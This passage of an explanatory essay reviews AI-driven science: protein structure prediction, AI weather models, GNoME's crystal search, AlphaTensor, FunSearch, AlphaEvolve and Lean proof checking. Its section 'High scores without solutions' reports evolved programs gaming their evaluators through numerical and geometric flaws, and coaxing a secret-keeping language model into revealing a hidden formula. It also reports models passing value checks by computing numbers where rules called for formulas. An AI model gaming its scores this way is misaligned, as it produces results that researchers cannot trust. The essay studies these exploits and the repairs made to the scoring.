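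At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. CASP's usual score averages the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* places in the range of experimental structures. One assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that the entrant, which the organisers knew only as group 427, was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated somehow.

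Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold on structures added to the PDB after its training data ended. Among 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. AlphaFold had therefore learned something general about how proteins fold and was not limited to proteins that someone had already measured. That matters for human biology because decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*).

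For single proteins, the contest has since reached the limits of its evaluator, the experimentally measured structures. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) review CASP16, the 2024 round, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Accuracy on single proteins had hardly changed since 2022, and they think most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. When predictions are this accurate, a disagreement no longer shows whether the prediction or the measurement is wrong, and for three targets an assessor used the comparison to suggest corrections to the measured structure.

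### Where the measurements run out

Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold was trained to produce the structure "most likely to appear as part of a PDB structure", which is a proxy for the shape a protein has in a living cell. This proxy works very well for a protein with one stable shape and many known relatives, and less well for other problems.

At CASP16, deep learning did no better than older methods at predicting the structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Both did badly when the PDB archive held no similar structure. The PDB takes in around 20,000 structures a year, but it released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason for the failure, though they allow that RNA's different chemistry may make the problem inherently harder.

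Antibodies are also difficult because the immune system creates new ones to fit whatever invades the body, so an antibody and its target have no long shared history of matching mutations. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* links the lower accuracy on such pairs to this lack of shared history. Hitawala and Gray (2025), in *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antibody and nanobody docking*, tested AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version. A single run placed the antibody on its target with high accuracy in only about one case in nine, and failed in more than half. The system did better when it predicted the antibody's most variable loop correctly. At CASP16, the strongest group on these problems combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method and made a very large number of tries, but still scored poorly on three of eight targets.

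AlphaFold 3's accuracy in placing drug-like molecules depends on how familiar the molecule is. At CASP16, its median error was just over 1 ångström, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider about half of its placements good enough for a working chemist. However, the archive already contained the same proteins and fragments of many of the molecules, and the group cites a separate benchmark in which accuracy fell dramatically for novel combinations.

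Competitors did much worse at predicting how tightly a molecule binds. The rank correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was only 0.42, and it didn't improve when the organisers gave them the measured structures. The PDB is a collection of structures, and knowing the right structure was not enough to predict binding strength, the property that drug designers care about.

Newer systems have moved some of these limits. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, described a system called IsoDDE. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports that it doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on combinations of protein and drug molecule very different from the training data. Clinical Laboratory International adds that it also improved on antibodies and binding strength. So accuracy can improve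 even where data are sparse, and a better method can get more out of the same measurements. Since IsoDDE is proprietary, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from extra data.

Many proteins switch between several shapes, and some have regions with no fixed shape. CASP16 included ten targets with more than one shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but found an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape for only one target. The archive held distant relatives of that target in the same shape.

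In another challenge, competitors modelled a flexible link, six residues long, between two parts of a bacterial protein. They could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with an estimate of how much time the link spends in each. Experimenters had made two kinds of measurement. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best fitted one ranked low on the other. Here both the training data and the evaluator are weak. A single set of coordinates can't describe a molecule that keeps moving, and researchers don't yet know how to weigh one indirect measurement against another.

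The organisers built the 2026 contest around these weaknesses. CASP (2026) made antibody complexes a separate category and called them a major failure area for deep learning. In its request for targets, CASP told experimenters that a structure AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably too easy. Harder targets make the contest more useful, but they also mean that a lower average score in 2026 than in 2020 would not show that the methods had got worse.

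Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, write that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories of an international protein structure prediction competition, including antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side, scores the candidates and keeps the best. It therefore uses a learned evaluator to guide its search, much as AlphaFold does when it picks among its five networks. The rankings alone don't show how close the team's predictions came to the measured structures.

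General-purpose AI agents are a useful comparison because they can plan. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested leading coding agents on predicting protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. Their ability to plan did not make up for missing measurements or the lack of a good way to score predictions.

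### Weather: a check that arrives every day

Weather forecasters only have to wait to find out whether a forecast was right. They also have a long record to learn from. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps in that record, which meteorologists fill by reanalysis. They run a physics-based weather model over past decades and keep correcting it toward the observations. This produces an hourly estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point on a global grid. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, is partly a measured database and partly a simulation.

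GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, was trained on forty years of ERA5 data. It takes in two states of the atmosphere twelve hours apart and generates a plausible state for twelve hours after the second. It then uses that state as input and repeats the step until the forecast covers fifteen days. Forecasters can run this process many times to get a range of possible futures and estimate the chance of a storm. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the computing used to train GenCast cost around $10,000.

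In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The Centre has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. IFP notes that people already use such models to prepare for disasters and to decide when to plant crops, though the models have not discovered any new weather phenomena.

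The choice of score still affects the quality of forecasts. Many earlier AI weather models learned by minimising their average squared error, which rewards hedging. If a storm could hit either of two coasts, predicting light rain over both gets a better score than predicting an intense storm over the wrong one. These models' long-range forecasts were therefore blurred and tended to understate extremes. GenCast avoids much of this because it learns to generate separate, realistic forecasts, and its evaluation covers the whole range of them.

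A weather model also can't improve its score by changing the weather, and it doesn't have to choose experiments, because the next observation comes whatever it predicts. This makes forecasting very different from laboratory science, where researchers have to choose which experiments to run.

Forty years contain only about 15,000 days, however, and very few of them include the most violent storms. In 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes and typhoons from the data, trained an AI weather model on the rest, and tested it on category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated them. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could apply some of what it had learned from the other. As with proteins, a model can apply what it has learned to new cases, but does badly on kinds of cases that are entirely absent from its training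 data.

### GNoME: a score from physics

GNoME used density functional theory (DFT) to test whether crystals that nobody had made would be stable, since no archive could contain that information. DFT estimates the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics. Solving the full equations for every electron is far too slow, so DFT works with the overall electron density and approximates how electrons affect one another.

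The energy matters because a crystal tends to break down if its atoms could reach a lower energy in some other arrangement. For example, the atoms in an invented compound AB, which has equal numbers of A and B, could instead form a mixture of A₃B and AB₃. If the mixture has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom, AB is stable against breaking down into it at −1.1 but not at −0.9. Repeating the comparison for every known competitor gives a boundary of lowest energies, which chemists call the convex hull, and a crystal on the boundary counts as stable. This classification is always provisional, since somebody may later find a competitor with lower energy.

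*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME searched for stable crystals. It began with networks trained on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. One part of the system created candidates by replacing some or all of one element's atoms in a known crystal with another element, which yielded more than a billion candidates over the project. Ten networks estimated each candidate's energy, and the system discarded those that looked unstable. The team then used DFT to calculate the energies of the most promising ones. The results, good and bad, went into the training data for the next set of networks, and the stable crystals became starting points for new swaps. The team ran this loop six times.

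Another part of the system started from a chemical formula alone. If the networks rated the formula as promising, the system generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms and used DFT to adjust each one into a low-energy structure.

The networks thus served as a fast screen before the slower DFT calculations, and each round improved the screen. The share of structures passing the screen that were stable according to DFT rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% by the end. For formulas alone, the success rate rose from under 3% to 33%, compared with about 1% in earlier work by others. A rise from 1% to 80% cuts the DFT calculations needed per stable crystal from 100 to 1.25.

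GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable by comparison with earlier databases. When the team also compared the new structures with one another, only 381,000 still counted as stable. The list of stable crystals still grew roughly ninefold, from about 48,000.

GNoME applied its designers' fixed rule to select the next calculations, a step similar to a scientist's choice of experiment. The rule was to test the candidates with the lowest predicted energies. The networks only estimated those energies. People chose stability as the property to look for, the approximation of DFT and the number of rounds.

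### Are the crystals new, real and useful?

Merchant and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence for their predictions. When they recalculated some of the crystals with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of those with two or three elements remained stable, as did 87% of those with four. They also found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

Because GNoME worked from 2021 versions of the databases, the 736 matches show that the method can find real crystals, but not how often it is right. Chemists had tried to make only a tiny part of the list, presumably the part that looked easiest or most interesting, and failed attempts rarely reach a database. Merchant and colleagues list questions that the energy calculation does not settle, including the effects of vibration and of disorder in the arrangement of atoms, and whether anyone can make the crystal.

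In 2024 two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined part of the list and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling substances "materials" when they had no demonstrated function. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that others had already made.

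Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, similarly argues that most of the finds were substitutions within known structure types, and that GNoME could not move far from those types. Merchant and colleagues counted more than 45,500 new structure types, against 8,000 in the Materials Project, and said that simple substitution could not have produced them. Both claims can be true, because with 45,500 new types among 381,000 crystals, most of the crystals can still be variants of a known type or of one another. GNoME did reach new types, but usually through a series of small changes to known crystals.

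Merchant and colleagues screened the list for possible applications. They found 528 promising conductors of lithium ions, which battery makers want, about 25 times as many as an earlier study had found by the same method. But they did this screening by calculation too. A battery material also has to be cheap, safe and possible to manufacture, and a low energy does not guarantee any of these.

A robotic laboratory seemed to supply some of the missing evidence. On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The targets came from DFT calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind. Robots mixed and heated powders and recorded how each product scattered X-rays, and software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target. If an attempt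 failed, the system proposed another recipe.

In early 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues went through the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In their view, the software had often matched the patterns badly. A deeper problem was that the calculations assumed each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas real crystals are often disordered, with two elements sharing the same positions at random. They argued that many of the supposedly new compounds were disordered materials that were already known.

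Ceder's team accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better. They replied that they had meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and maintained that it had made its targets. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics but a weaker defence of the claim to novelty. The robots could make powders without help, but the evaluator could not reliably tell a new ordered crystal from a known disordered one. The calculations used to choose the targets had the same limitation, so the evaluator was poorly suited to catching mistakes in them.

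### How far each kind of evaluator reaches

A measured database records observations of the real world, so any errors in the PDB come from experiments and not from a mistaken theory of folding. But a database can only check predictions about things that have already been measured. When AlphaFold predicts the structure of an unfamiliar kind of antibody, nothing in the PDB can correct it, and checking the prediction takes months of laboratory work. AlphaFold can predict the structures of proteins that nobody has measured, but it becomes less reliable the more they differ from the kinds that people have measured.

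A simulator can score anything that the programmer can describe. GNoME's first networks were trained only on crystals of up to four elements, but the system could still propose crystals with five or six, calculate their energies and learn from the results. Merchant and colleagues accumulated hundreds of millions of such calculations in a few years, and no laboratory could have made that many crystals.

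But the calculations all leave out the same things. If DFT ignores disorder, running a thousand times as many calculations won't correct for it. The 80% hit rate measures only agreement with DFT. A long search may even favour crystals that the simulator gets wrong, as any search does with an imperfect score. The recalculation with the more accurate version of DFT gives a rough test of this. About 90% of the comparable crystals already in the Materials Project stayed stable, against 84% of GNoME's. The gap is consistent with mild over-optimisation, though the new crystals may just be harder to calculate. It is small enough that most of the finds can't be artefacts of the less accurate method. However, the comparison would not reveal an error shared by both versions of DFT.

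Combining the two kinds of evaluator can help with both problems. Weather reanalysis, for example, uses observations to correct a physical model and uses the model to fill gaps in the observations. At CASP16, the best results on antibodies and RNA came from groups that combined physics-based methods with deep learning.

More measurements would also help. OpenBind, a British project, aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules within five years, nearly twice as many as the Protein Data Bank (PDB) has collected since 1971. At the PDB's average of $100,000 per structure, they would cost $50 billion, so the project depends on making each measurement far cheaper.

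## Programs that grade programs: AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

GNoME's score approximated physics, but many mathematical problems allow an exact score. If a problem asks for an object, such as a set of points or a method of calculation, with certain properties, a short program can often test all of those properties. Any object that passes is a solution, however it was found. Google DeepMind built AlphaTensor (2022), FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) around such programs.

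### AlphaTensor: checking a method for every possible input

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. His method also works on blocks of numbers, so it eliminates a larger share of the multiplications in larger matrices. Applied at two levels, it multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

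Checking such a scheme takes only algebra. If the two matrices have entries $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$, the top right entry of their product is $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$. Strassen's scheme gets this entry by adding two of its seven products:

$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22})+(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}=a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}.$$

The unwanted term $a_{11}b_{22}$ cancels for any values of the matrix entries. A checker can therefore establish that a scheme works for every pair of matrices by expanding the formulas and comparing the coefficients with the correct ones. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, which a computer can compare in a fraction of a second.

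Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for schemes into a single-player game. The correct coefficients form a three-dimensional block of numbers, or tensor, $\mathcal{T}$. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the player wins by reducing the block to zeros. The moves of a finished game then add up to the original block:

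$$\mathcal{T}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{u}^{(r)}\otimes\mathbf{v}^{(r)}\otimes\mathbf{w}^{(r)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}^{(r)}$ and $\mathbf{v}^{(r)}$ give the combinations of entries to multiply together at step $r$, $\mathbf{w}^{(r)}$ gives the places in the answer where the result belongs, and $R$ is the number of multiplications. The player loses one point per move and, if they run out of moves, receives a further penalty based on how many more moves the remaining block could need. Every win produces a correct scheme, and schemes with higher scores are faster.

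Most versions of the game offer more than a trillion possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. AlphaTensor's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how many more are needed to finish the game. A tree search uses both to look ahead before choosing a move. The network learned partly from its own games and partly from made-up examples with known solutions. The team could produce as many of these examples as it liked, because multiplying out a random scheme to get its block is easy, even though finding a scheme for a given block is very hard.

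AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, but nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in that arithmetic for fifty years. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. When Fawzi and colleagues changed the score to the measured running time on particular chips, the same system found schemes that ran faster on those chips.

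### FunSearch: evolving a rule

AlphaTensor was designed for one kind of problem. FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), can work on any problem for which the user can write an evaluation function.

Their main example is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points in $n$ dimensions, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be, but they know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around $3^{1600}$. But a cap set is easy to check. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so checking a set of 512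 points takes 130,816 look-ups, one for each pair.

FunSearch works on the problem as follows.

1. The user writes the evaluation function, which returns the size of a valid set, and a skeleton program. The skeleton goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The only missing piece is the rule that assigns the priorities, and the starting rule gives every point the same one.
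2. The system picks two earlier versions of the rule, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. A language model writes the next version.
3. The system runs the skeleton with the new rule and scores the result. It discards programs that crash, take too long or return something invalid.
4. The surviving programs join a database of separate populations, or "islands". From time to time the system wipes out the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from one of the others. This keeps several approaches alive, so that the search is less likely to get stuck on an early success.

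The language model was Codey, a Google model for writing code, and the team didn't train it on the problem. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

The result was a short program that people could read, which helped with the related question of how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. A FunSearch program raised the proven minimum growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184 per dimension (the proven maximum is 2.756). The researchers read the program, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, and used this symmetry to raise the minimum further.

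### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps this loop. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, and the language model then rewrites the program over and over. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, reproduce DeepMind's comparison of the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
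| Code it evolves | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time allowed per evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors or specialised chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Choice of language model | small ones; larger ones didn't help | the best models help |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, background and feedback |
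| Scores | one | several at once |

The second and third rows are connected because a better generator needs fewer tries, which allows a slower evaluator. A million evaluations of 20 minutes each would take 38 years on one processor, or about three months on the 150 that FunSearch typically used. Five thousand evaluations of two hours each would take less than three days on the same 150 processors.

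Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In one, called "search mode", each evolved program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to search for an answer, and its score is the quality of the best answer it finds. One slow, compute-heavy call to a language model can thus set off millions of tries that each take little compute. Each new program starts from the best answer so far, so the highest-scoring programs tend to make large changes early in a run and fine adjustments later.

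In "generalizer mode", the program has to solve the problem for every size $n$, and its score is an average over many sizes. One test problem was to find how far a stack of $n$ blocks can lean out over the edge of a table. The system received the scoring code without the puzzle's name, and the language model worked out the correct rule from the code within one or two rounds, though it may have recognised the puzzle, which is a classic. On an open problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, this mode produced a slightly better construction for an infinite family of primes, and two other AI systems then proved the construction correct.

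Good scores at the sizes tested don't guarantee a general solution. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of these, but the team also plotted one program's results for other grids, and those tilings were often suboptimal.

### From a score to a record: spheres in eleven dimensions

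The kissing number is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as anyone can check with coins. In eleven dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 balls around the central one, and the team asked AlphaEvolve to find one with 593.

If every ball has radius 1, the centres $x_1,\dots,x_{593}$ must lie at distance 2 from the centre of the middle ball and at least 2 from one another. The evaluator placed the balls in the directions that the program proposed and added up the overlaps:

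$$L=\sum_{i<j}\max\bigl(0,\;2-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\bigr).$$

A valid arrangement has $L=0$, which six coins around a seventh can achieve. When seven coins are evenly spaced around an eighth, each neighbouring pair overlaps by about 0.26, so $L$ is about 1.85. No arrangement of seven coins around an eighth reaches $L=0$.

This score gives partial credit because $L$ falls a little whenever two overlapping balls move apart. A program can therefore improve a bad arrangement step by step.

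Computers round numbers, so the computed total overlap usually can't reach exactly zero. The team accepted a total below about $10^{-20}$ and then proved that an exact arrangement exists close by. The kissing number in eleven dimensions is therefore at least 593. It could still be as high as 868, the best proven upper limit, because AlphaEvolve searches for examples, and finding one doesn't rule out a better one.

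### What the 67 problems showed

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some solved and some open. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. For example, it packed eleven unit cubes into a cube of side 2.895, where the previous best was 2.912. It also placed 112 points on a 64×64 grid so that no three formed an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had suspected that 112 was possible but had reached only 110 after months of trying. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

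The team compared language models on a problem about how evenly a function can overlap with copies of itself. One model cost about 15 times as much as the other per unit of text it read and 30 times as much per unit it wrote. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem about sets made up of lines, however, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using only expensive models was sometimes worse than mixing in a cheap one, perhaps because weaker models add variety. Running 20 searches in parallel instead of two found good answers sooner but took more calls in total.

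AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements in a program led to small improvements in its score, and it sometimes struggled when they didn't. The team could often help by designing a smoother score. One puzzle is to find seven endless cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. The team scored each attempt by adding up the squared errors in the distances between the cylinders, which gives credit for near misses that a count of touching pairs would ignore. AlphaEvolve solved the puzzle to within rounding error in two hours. With eight cylinders it got stuck at an error of 0.003, which is a hint, but not proof, that eight is impossible.

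A smoother score was not always enough. In another problem, the goal is to build a long row of plus and minus signs in which the two stay nearly balanced, both along the whole row and along every second sign, every third sign and so on. With the tolerance the team chose, the longest such row has 1,160 signs. The team gave partial credit for rows that nearly worked, but AlphaEvolve's progress slowed at 200 signs. It reached 380 after the team gave it a hint about the likely structure.

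Hints like this made a large difference throughout. AlphaEvolve did much better when experts on the problem used it, and on one problem it improved greatly after the team told it only what size of construction was possible. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably unsuited to problems that need deep new ones.

The team's searches for counterexamples to open conjectures are harder to interpret. Most found nothing, which could mean that the conjecture is true or that the search was too weak. One failed search, though, revealed a mistake. The team expected AlphaEvolve to rule out every pair of constants outside a certain region, but it kept failing to rule out a narrow strip. The team had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions. They conjectured new inequalities that took it into account, and another mathematician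 later proved them.

### High scores without solutions

Evolved programs also raised their scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator. In the first problem the team tried, the scoring code estimated integrals numerically and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always eventually proposed a very irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, and received an impossibly high score. On later problems of this kind, the team allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave much less room for such errors.

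AlphaEvolve also exploited a geometric mistake in an evaluator. The problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network, given any share of the possible links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the curve of true minimum values bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through values no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as it could manage, and got an area smaller than the proven minimum. The team then replaced the straight lines with ones that can't fall below the true curve, and AlphaEvolve converged on the correct answer.

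The team caught this error because the problem had already been solved, so they could see that the score was too good. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the record could be a discovery or an exploit, and only a stricter check can show which. In some experiments the team used a fast evaluator with rounded arithmetic alongside a slower one with exact fractions.

The most elaborate exploit involved a second language model. In a guessing game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. For a penalty, they could see its value at a point or put a simple question to a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. After a while, AlphaEvolve found ways of phrasing the question that made the model reveal the formula, and the best programs got it to do so as quickly as possible. The team then restricted the model to answering "yes"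 or "no". This stopped the leak, but the model often answered hard questions wrongly, which made the scores noisier.

In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) reports the same cycle of exploit and repair. He ran about ten experiments on each of three problems and closed loopholes in the scoring between runs. As one precaution, he tested each program on several randomly relabelled copies of a problem and typically counted the worst result, so that a program couldn't score well by relying on arbitrary labels.

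Exploits also occur outside evolved programs. When Wang and colleagues asked language models for exact formulas, they first checked whether each answer's value was correct to as many as 20 decimal places. A model can pass that test without finding a formula by writing code that calculates the number. A second check, which relied on a language model, flagged 50 answers from one version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had the right value but broke the rules.

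An evaluator's score can be exact and still be only a proxy for what researchers want to know. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to know how a certain quantity behaves as numbers grow without limit. AlphaEvolve found examples near one billion that seemed to beat the expected growth rate. The evaluator had measured each example correctly, but the team worked out that the advantage would disappear at larger sizes.

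### Is the loop agentic?

DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve a coding agent. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to encryption software, calls it an "agentic framework" but explains that a human programmer first supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

In this loop, the language model reads some earlier programs and writes another, and a fixed rule selects which programs to keep using scores the evaluator has already measured. Most of the loop isn't agentic, since it doesn't choose actions by predicting their consequences. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and have no effect on the world outside it. They can't rewrite the evaluator, although they can exploit its mistakes. Bérczi describes the evaluator as "immutable mathematics", because changing it would change the question.

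Selection keeps whatever scores well, and a program that triggers a rounding error can score very well. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without any agent intending it, so the exploits don't show that the system wanted to cheat.

Some parts of these systems do plan. AlphaTensor looks several moves ahead, as a chess program does, although its moves only subtract numbers from a block. AlphaEvolve's language model can reason about how to raise a score, as it did with the stack of blocks. In the guessing game, wrong guesses could end the run, so the evolved programs gathered information before answering. This small-scale agentic behaviour emerged from a loop that had no plan, because the score rewarded it.

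People also did much of the planning. They chose the problems, gave hints, noticed exploits and rewrote the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months on such adjustments. AlphaEvolve's results are good evidence that a system can produce new mathematics without pursuing goals in the world, but people's involvement makes them weaker evidence that a whole research project can do without planning.

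### Newer results, and fewer tries

Systems of this kind have become cheaper and more widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports setting ten new records in a public table of circle packings at a total cost of $28. Its system is a single script that calls a language model once per round and keeps only the best program so far. A separate program checks the packings.

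In *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026) looked for better error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that a receiver can repair damage. One of their codes turns 21 bits into 172 so that any two encoded messages differ in at least 66 places, which lets a receiver correct up to 32 wrong bits. There are only about two million messages, so a computer can check the minimum difference by going through all of them. The system found seven record-breaking codes, which led to improvements in 22 entries of the standard tables. When progress stalled, new strategies, some from experts, redirected the search.

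Understanding a result can take longer than finding it. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes a search for large cube-like structures inside a family of graphs. Overnight, AlphaEvolve found a program that did much better than anything the mathematicians had found. They took several days to work out what it was doing, which gave them a general construction within a constant factor of the best possible.

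GPT-5.6 Sol found all six new solutions that Wang and colleagues report without using an evolutionary loop, and failed on the other 97 of the 103 unsolved problems. GPT-5.4 Pro also found three of the six. The researchers gave each model a problem, in most cases only once, and ran the evaluator on its answer. By comparison, FunSearch used its evaluator about a million times on a problem, and AlphaEvolve uses one thousands of times. The evaluator confirmed GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions but didn't guide the search for them, although similar checks may have helped to train the model.

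## Proof checkers, and mathematics done without them

AlphaEvolve's evaluators tested particular objects, such as an arrangement of balls. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, so mathematicians need a proof. The evaluator for a proof is a proof checker, and Ding and colleagues treat formal theorem proving as the purest case of research with a built-in evaluator. But since 2025 AI has also produced a lot of mathematics without a proof checker, so the field is a good test of how far AI's scientific successes depended on evaluators.

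### What Lean certifies

Lean takes in a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results that Lean has already accepted. Here is a complete example:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
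  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if $a$ and $b$ are each twice some whole number, so is $a+b$. The other three are the proof. They call those whole numbers $m$ and $n$, use $m+n$ as the number whose double is $a+b$, and leave the arithmetic to `omega`, a procedure that fills in the small steps for the kernel to check. If the proof had used $m \times n$ instead, Lean would have rejected it with an error message. Longer proofs can cite anything in mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

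Lean doesn't check that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that one natural number $a$ is always at least as large as another, $b$, and types the goal as $a-b\ge 0$. Lean will accept a one-line proof even when $a$ is smaller than $b$, because the typed statement is true for all natural numbers.

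*Palomar* (Tao, 2026), which announces a public registry of Lean-verified results, lists three things to check: that Lean accepts the proof, that the author hasn't added axioms, and that the formal statement matches the informal one. A computer can check the first two, but the third requires someone who understands both statements. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the two statements match in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

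A formal proof may also cover less than the paper that comes with it. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the accompanying manuscripts make broader claims, including that infinitely many such spaces exist.

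Lean also does not check whether a theorem is interesting or its proof illuminating. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's write-up of one result buried the crucial idea deep in the paper, and that the Lean proof gave him no understanding of it.

Checking a Lean proof is quick, but writing one used to take years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 person-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November the same job took 30 hours. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes putting his own 145-page paper into Lean in about 36 hours. A proof written in ordinary language can therefore get a nearly perfect final check within days, which was not possible in 2025.

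### AlphaProof: a checker at every stage

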